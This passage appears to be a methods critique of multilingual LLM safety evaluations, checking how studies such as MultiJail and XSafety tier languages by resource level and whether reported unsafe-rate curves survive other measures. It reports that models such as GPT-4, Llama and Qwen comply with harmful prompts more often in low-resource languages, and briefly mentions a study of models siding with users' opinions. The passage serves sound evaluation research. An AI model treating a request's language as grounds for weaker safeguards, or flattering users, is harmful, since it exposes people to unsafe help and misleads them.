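| Hebrew | 7.12% | Medium | Medium |
| Thai | 10.38% | Medium | Medium |
| Bengali | 13.27% | Medium | Low |
| Guarani | 15.96% | Low | Low |
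| Hmong | 28.85% | Low | Low |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | Low | Low |
| Zulu | 53.08% | Low | Low |

The average unsafe rates for the Joshi tiers, from high to low resource, are 3.4%, 8.3% and 35.2%. For the Common Crawl tiers, they are 1.6%, 6.0% and 30.8%. Three languages change tier between the two classifications, as in MultiJail, but the average unsafe rate rises as resource level falls under both. The rank correlation between tier and unsafe rate is −0.86 for Joshi and −0.90 for Common Crawl.

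The result also holds under the changes that disrupted ChatGPT's curve. Moving Bengali to the medium Common Crawl tier gives unsafe rates of 1.6%, 7.2% and 35.2%. Leaving Bengali out or moving Hebrew has almost no effect. Without Zulu, the least safe language, the low Joshi tier still averages 29.3%.

Unsafe rates are also higher among languages with fewer speakers. The four most widely spoken languages (Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali) average 6.5%, and the other eight average 20.2%. In MultiJail, by contrast, GPT-4's average was slightly higher for the widely spoken group. Yong and colleagues' low-tier languages have few speakers, little text and little labelled data, so nearly any measure would rank them near the bottom. This makes their finding robust to the choice of measure, but it also means their data can't show which kind of scarcity matters.

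The two teams used different prompts, which could in principle explain the difference between the datasets. But both tested the same version of GPT-4, and five languages appear in both studies.

| GPT-4's unsafe rate | Italian | Chinese | Arabic | Thai | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 2.54% | 3.49% | 3.49% | 5.08% | 12.70% |
| Yong and colleagues | 0.58% | 2.69% | 3.65% | 10.38% | 13.27% |

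The order is the same apart from a tie, and the averages are close, at 5.5% and 6.1%, so the choice of languages is the more likely explanation. MultiJail's scale ends with Swahili and Javanese, where GPT-4's unsafe rates are 6.35% and 11.43%. Yong and colleagues' scale extends to languages with even less text, where the rates range from 16% to 53%. Because those rates are so far from the rest, moving a language such as Hindi by one tier can't change the overall pattern. When only Yong and colleagues' eight high- and medium-tier languages are included, the correlation between unsafe rate and Joshi tier weakens from −0.86 to −0.55.

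The wider range can't be the whole explanation if it is measured by Joshi class. Zulu and Swahili are both in class 2, yet Zulu's unsafe rate in one study is about eight times Swahili's in the other. Some of that gap may come from translation, since people translated the MultiJail prompts and Yong and colleagues used software. Some may also come from how the two teams judged responses. Class 2 may also cover languages with very different amounts of text, in which case the class is too broad and the amount of text could still matter.

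### How little nine or twelve languages can settle

If resource level were unrelated to safety, the unsafe rates of three tiers of three languages each would be equally likely to fall in any of six orders. A steady rise across the tiers, like ChatGPT's when languages are ranked by Common Crawl share, would therefore appear by chance one time in six.

GPT-4's gap between the low tier and the other languages is much harder to attribute to chance. Its three highest unsafe rates in MultiJail are in the three languages of the low Common Crawl tier. There are 84 ways to pick three languages from nine, so the probability of a random match is 1 in 84. In Yong and colleagues' data, the four languages of the low Joshi tier have the four highest rates, and the probability is 1 in 495. These probabilities somewhat overstate the evidence, because they test a pattern that was already visible in the results,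 but they still show that two of the results are fairly strong and one is weak.

The correlations are also very uncertain. With nine languages, a correlation of −0.64 has a rough 95% interval from about −0.9 to 0. A difference of 0.03 between two measures is negligible by comparison, and even the difference between −0.69 for web share and −0.23 for speakers could be much smaller in another set of languages.

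Only languages that the measures place differently can show which measure predicts safety better. Across both studies, four languages change tier between Common Crawl share and Joshi class, and their unsafe rates don't all support the same measure. Arabic and Korean fit well in their high Joshi tier, because GPT-4's rates in them are close to its rates in Chinese and Italian. Bengali fits better in its low Common Crawl tier, because its rate is far above Thai's and close to Javanese's. Hindi's rate, 6.54%, is above every other rate in the high Joshi tier but below three of the four in the medium Joshi tier, so it doesn't clearly support either measure.

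## Checking the curves in published studies

Five questions are enough to check most published curves of unsafe rates against resource level.

1. Which measure did the researchers use, and can a reader look up its value for each language?
2. What date do the figures come from, and does it roughly match the text that the models learnt from?
3. Where are the cut-offs, and did the researchers choose them before seeing the unsafe rates?
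4. How many languages are in each tier, and does one of them decide the tier's average?
5. Does the result hold under a second measure?

The last question is the most useful, but readers need an unsafe rate for every language to answer it. They can get these rates from the data that Kanepajs and colleagues released. Even the first question is hard to answer for the study by Shen and colleagues.

Several studies should be checked this way. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, an early alternative to MultiJail with 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three small open models in 18 languages, and *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested one such model in six languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test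 of two models by government AI institutes from several countries. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used resource tiers in the same way, but measured how often models side with a user's opinion, right or wrong, rather than an unsafe rate.

A dash in the table means that the study's description of its languages gives no answer.

| Study | Measure and date | Cut-offs | Languages per tier, high to low | Under a second measure |
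|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Common Crawl share, 2023 | 1% and 0.1% | 3, 3, 3 | GPT-4's low tier stays less safe than its high tier, but ChatGPT's steady rise disappears |
| Yong and colleagues | Joshi class, 2020 | Classes 0–2, 3 and 4–5 | 4, 4, 4 | Holds |
| Wang and colleagues | Share of pretraining data, 2020 and 2023 | None | Ten languages, no tiers | Bengali is still the least safe, but Japanese doesn't fit |
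| *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* | MultiJail's tiers, 2023 | 1% and 0.1% | 4, 3, 3 | Holds |
| Ifebi and colleagues | "Training-data availability", no date | – | 5, 4, 4, 5 | The main step probably shrinks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly MultiJail's tiers, 2023 | – | 3, 3, 3 | The English maximum holds |
| Shah and colleagues | Joshi class, 2020, with changes | – | 19, 14, 5 | Hindi would move up |
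| Gaikwad | None | – | English and five others | The gap with English holds |
| Vij and colleagues | "Higher-" and "lower-resourced" | – | – | The gap with English holds |

### XSafety's narrow range

Wang and colleagues chose languages that had many native speakers, because unsafe responses in those languages could harm more people, and in which the models of the time could already hold a conversation. The list they cite ranks languages by total speakers rather than native speakers. They considered the amount of pretraining data only after choosing the languages, observing that the least safe ones, such as Bengali, Hindi, Japanese and Arabic, generally had the least data.

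The table lists ChatGPT's unsafe rates alongside each language's share of GPT-3's training data, the closest available figures for ChatGPT's own. Wang and colleagues give a combined share of 1.22% for seven of the languages, so the Japanese share is calculated by subtracting the other six.

| Language | ChatGPT's unsafe rate | Share of GPT-3's training data | Tier by web share, 2023 | Tier by Joshi class |
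|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 92.65% | High | High |
| Chinese | 8.1% | 0.10% | High | High |
| Spanish | 8.5% | 0.77% | High | High |
| Arabic | 9.2% | 0.03% | Medium | High |
| Russian | 12.5% | 0.19% | High | High |
| French | 13.7% | 1.82% | High | High |
| German | 14.7% | 1.47% | High | High |
| Hindi | 18.3% | 0.01% | Medium | High |
| Japanese | 21.0% | About 0.11% | High | High |
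| Bengali | 37.4% | Under 0.01% | Low | Medium |

Japanese is hard to describe as low-resource. It makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl and is in the top Joshi class. GPT-3's training data contained about as much Japanese as Chinese, yet ChatGPT was far safer in Chinese. French and German had the most text after English, but ChatGPT's unsafe rates in them were only middling. Across the nine non-English languages, the rank correlation between a language's share of GPT-3's training data and ChatGPT's unsafe rate in that language is only about −0.3.

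Arabic is among the four least safe languages only because of Vicuna, which had an unsafe rate of 56.6% in Arabic. ChatGPT was safer in Arabic than in French, and Google's PaLM-2 was safer in Arabic than in Chinese.

XSafety chose languages by number of speakers and by the models' ability in them, which excluded the lowest-resource languages. It includes all seven languages in Joshi class 5 but none from classes 0 to 2, which contain almost every language Joshi and colleagues classified. Bengali is its only low-resource language when classified by 2023 web share, and it has none when classified by November 2024 web share.

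ChatGPT's unsafe rate, excluding English, averages 13.1% in the high web-share tier, 13.8% in the medium tier and 37.4% in Bengali. Grouping by Joshi class gives 13.3% in the high tier and the same 37.4% for Bengali, now alone in the medium tier. Both curves are flat until Bengali, and it's impossible to tell from one language whether the cause is a shortage of text or something particular to Bengali. XSafety better supports the simpler finding that all four models had their lowest unsafe rate in English, which is true however the other nine languages are ranked.

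Even the order of those languages is uncertain. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the responses, then had two people relabel 250 of ChatGPT's own responses in each of eight languages, excluding Arabic and Bengali. Japanese was still the least safe, with 10.6% of responses labeled unsafe, but Spanish was at 9.5%, a difference of about three responses.

### Old tiers and new models

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* still used MultiJail's 2023 tiers in May 2026. Its unsafe rates for models before the extra safety training show how much the use of these tiers matters. In the next table, the high tier includes English, as in the study, and its average is derived from the published average over all ten languages.

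| Grouping | Qwen-3-8B: high / medium / low | Llama-3-8B: high / medium / low |
|---|---|---|
| MultiJail's tiers | 11.1% / 11.9% / 45.6% | 12.4% / 13.2% / 41.0% |
| Bengali becomes medium | 11.1% / 14.4% / 57.3% | 12.4% / 13.4% / 54.4% |
| Joshi class | 11.7% / 15.9% / 57.3% | 13.1% / 12.4% / 54.4% |
| MultiJail's tiers without Swahili | 11.1% / 11.9% / 21.0% | 12.4% / 13.2% / 26.7% |

The old tiers don't undermine this study's findings. Moving Bengali to a higher tier makes the low tier's results even worse, because both models do much worse in Swahili than in Bengali. The study's claim that its method helps low-resource languages absent from its training data is also unaffected, because it is based on Swahili and Javanese, which are low-resource by both web share and Joshi class.

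The fourth question is more revealing because the researchers count invalid responses as failures. Qwen's rate in Swahili is 94.92%, more than four times its rate in any other low-tier language. After extra training with the off-policy version of their method, the rate was still 63.81%, made up of 6.67% unsafe responses and 57.14% invalid ones. They attribute the invalid responses to Qwen's weak ability to write Swahili. Before that training, most of the failures were therefore probably invalid responses too, and the original model's low-tier average is a poor estimate of how often it helps with harmful requests. The researchers report that this problem is specific to Qwen models in Swahili, so Llama-3's low-tier average is better evidence.

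Bengali was the worst language for both main models in the original MultiJail results, but it is unremarkable for Llama-3, whose rate is 13.97% in Bengali and 22.54% in Italian.

### Swahili in the third tier

Ifebi and colleagues grouped their 18 languages by "training-data availability in contemporary LLMs", but the list comes without shares or cut-offs.

| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
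| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese |

The study found that safety fell sharply between tiers 2 and 3 rather than declining gradually. With plainly translated prompts, the average unsafe rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from about 8% in tier 1 to more than 70% in tiers 3 and 4. The study also measured the share of combinations of language and prompt version (a plain translation or one of three altered forms) in which the model mostly refused. Between tiers 2 and 3, this share fell from 75% to 31% for both Llama and the multilingual model Aya, and from 88% to 50% for Qwen2.5.

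Swahili does not fit with the other three languages in tier 3. Its web share is about a hundredth of Indonesian's, and it is in the same Joshi class as Zulu, so both measures would put it in tier 4. Its unsafe rate was 96% for Qwen and 95% for Aya, so as one of four languages it accounts for about 24 percentage points of each model's tier 3 average.

The percentages are consistent with counts out of 16 in each of the two tiers, from four languages with four prompt versions per language. If the models refused in none of the four Swahili combinations, moving Swahili to tier 4 would raise the tier 3 figures to 42% for Llama and Aya and 67% for Qwen. The drop from tier 2 would then shrink by about a quarter for Llama and Aya and by almost half for Qwen.

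Ifebi and colleagues notice that Swahili is an outlier and take it as a sign that resource tier is an imperfect guide to safety. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that they put Swahili in the wrong tier. They also suggest that refusal breaks down at a threshold. Tier averages can't establish that, and readers can't check it by plotting the languages individually without a number for each one.

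Their figures for Aya in tier 4 are also hard to reconcile. The model complies in 95% of the combinations, but its average unsafe rate for plain translations is only about 35%.

Shah and colleagues credit their three tiers to Joshi and colleagues but put Hindi, a class 4 language, in the low tier with Tamil and Urdu. That tier has 14 languages, so moving one would probably change little. A bigger concern is how they define their bottom tier, five "zero-shot" languages including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. These languages are nearly absent from instruction tuning (training on examples of how to respond), whereas the higher tiers are based on how much text a language has in pretraining. All six models sided with users more often in the bottom tier than in the high one, by 11.1 to 36.4 percentage points, and Shah and colleagues conclude that coverage in the training data causes the difference. They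 may well be right, but they already assume part of that conclusion when they define the bottom tier by its coverage.

### When English is the least safe language

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 16 base models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They tested most of the models at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded every response from 0 to 5. The researchers counted grades of 4 and 5 as safe and treated invalid responses, 0.7% of the total, as missing.

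Their method from educational testing, item response theory, uses this equation for each configuration, prompt and language:

*log-odds of a safe response = α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]*

Here θ is the configuration's general safety and δ is its adjustment for the language. The prompt's difficulty is β, the language's difficulty is γ, and τ is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. The multiplier α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones. English is the reference language, so its δ, γ and τ are zero.

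In 22 configurations, English was the least safe of all ten languages. The abstract understates this result by describing those configurations as more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, which is true whichever of the other nine languages a reader calls low-resource.

The choice of English as the reference doesn't explain this. When Zhang and colleagues refitted the model with each of the other languages as the reference, English was the least safe language in 19 to 22 configurations. With only one setting per base model, it was the least safe in 6 of 16.

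The model families differ greatly in which languages are least safe. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, while Grok, from xAI, was least safe in English. The table gives the combined unsafe rates for all 16 Grok configurations, along with three measures of resource level.

| | English | Bengali | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's unsafe rate | 22.0% | 12.3% | 14.7% | 15.4% |
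| Common Crawl share | Over 40% | 0.093% | 0.0077% | Under 0.1% |
| Joshi class | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 or lower |
| All speakers (millions) | 1,493 | 274 | 95 | 69 |

English ranks first on all three measures, tied with Chinese and Arabic by Joshi class. Reordering the other languages can change the rest of the curve, but the peak stays at the well-resourced end because English has the highest unsafe rate in these configurations. For them, no measure that ranks English first can produce an unsafe rate that falls steadily as resource level rises. Mandarin has far more first-language speakers than English, so ranking by that number would move the peak to second place.

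Resource level may still matter among the other languages, even though Grok's unsafe rate is highest in English. The rate rises again from Bengali to Swahili and Javanese, as expected if a shortage of text mattered and something else made English worse.

Grok may seem safer in Swahili only because it doesn't understand the question. When Zhang and colleagues used another model to find and exclude such responses, the unsafe rate rose to 16.1% in Javanese and 22.3% in English, so the gap barely changed. Another possible explanation is that MultiJail's prompts were originally written in English and work best in that language. But the researchers also ran 53 of the configurations on part of XSafety, and English was again the least safe language in 22. Thirteen of XSafety's 14 prompt types come from a Chinese dataset, so English authorship is an unlikely explanation. However, the pattern didn't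 appear in all the same configurations on both datasets. Eight more GPT configurations showed it on XSafety than on MultiJail, and eight fewer Grok ones did.

The results for individual prompts depend more on the measure. Zhang and colleagues counted the prompts that were harder in each language than in English even after allowing for the language's general difficulty. The share was 44% in Javanese, 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven. These percentages don't measure the size of the safety gap. Javanese and Swahili rank lowest of the nine by web share and Joshi class, so they have the highest percentages, as expected on either measure. By total speakers, however, Swahili ranks in the middle. Bengali's percentage is no higher than that of some languages with much more text, so the percentages don't rise steadily as resource level falls.

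Some of the extra difficulty comes from bad translation. Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts and found noticeable problems in 106 of them, or 11%. In one Bengali prompt, a question about stealing a car became a question about warming it up. Translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ, but some of the most extreme values come from errors like this.

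Zhang and colleagues mostly follow MultiJail's tiers, but in one analysis they call Arabic high-resource, which matches its Joshi class but not its web share. This classification doesn't affect the English result.

### English against the rest

Gaikwad didn't use a resource measure. He gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 75 harmful prompts in English and machine translations of them in five other languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English, 5 in Tagalog, 7 each in Hindi and Yoruba, and 8 each in Swahili and Bengali. The unsafe response rate in those five languages was therefore 6.7% to 10.7%. When their results are pooled, the difference from English is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0013).

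These results would not form a convincing curve under any measure of resource level. Hindi has far more text than Yoruba but the same unsafe rate. With 75 prompts, the 95% intervals for Tagalog (about 3% to 15%) and Swahili (about 5% to 20%) mostly overlap. The test is evidence of a gap between English and other languages, but it doesn't show that the gap widens as resources fall.

Ifebi and colleagues tested the same model and found a very steep rise.

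| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | English | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaikwad | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| Ifebi and colleagues, plain translation | Not listed separately | 15% | 100% |

The two studies used different prompts and translation software, but their Yoruba figures probably differ mainly because they counted different things as unsafe. Gaikwad used a classifier that labels responses safe or unsafe. Ifebi and colleagues counted every response that wasn't a refusal, after removing very short ones and those that seemed to be in the wrong language. A rambling, useless answer in Yoruba would therefore count as unsafe in their study and probably as safe in his. A reader who compared only the studies' languages and tiers would miss this. Neither Yoruba figure is very reliable, and Gaikwad notes that no Yoruba speaker checked his labels.

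The joint government exercise, led by Singapore, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Vij and colleagues report that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, including in Mandarin and Japanese, and that every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. The comparison is with English, as in Gaikwad's test, so ranking the other languages differently wouldn't change the comparison.

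The exercise also found more gibberish in lower-resourced languages "such as Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili" (Swahili). This finding does depend on the measure of resource level, because Farsi is in Joshi class 4, with Korean, while Swahili is in class 2 and Telugu in class 1. The exercise scored responses for relevance as well as safety, so gibberish lowers a language's score even when it is harmless.

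### A model methods statement

A study can answer all five questions in one paragraph. This example uses GPT-4's results on MultiJail.

Resource level is a language's share of pages in Common Crawl, used as a proxy for the amount of pretraining text, which OpenAI hasn't published. The shares and the cut-offs of 1% and 0.1% come from Lai and colleagues (2023). The high-resource languages are Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, the medium-resource ones are Arabic, Korean and Thai, and the low-resource ones are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Lai and colleagues give no figure for Javanese, so its tier follows Deng and colleagues. Vietnamese (1.03%) and Bengali (0.093%) are close to a cut-off. The unsafe rate is the percentage of all 315 responses in a language, including invalid ones, that are unsafe. It averages 3.6% in the high tier, 4.1% in the medium tier and 10.2% in the low tier. Grouping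 the same languages by Joshi class (2020), with classes 4–5 as high, 3 as medium and 0–2 as low, gives 3.6%, 8.9% and 8.9%. The low tier has a higher unsafe rate than the high tier under both measures, with or without Bengali, but the medium tier is close to the high tier by page share and level with the low tier by Joshi class. The appendix lists every language's share, class and unsafe rate. Neither measure shows how much safety training GPT-4 received in each language.
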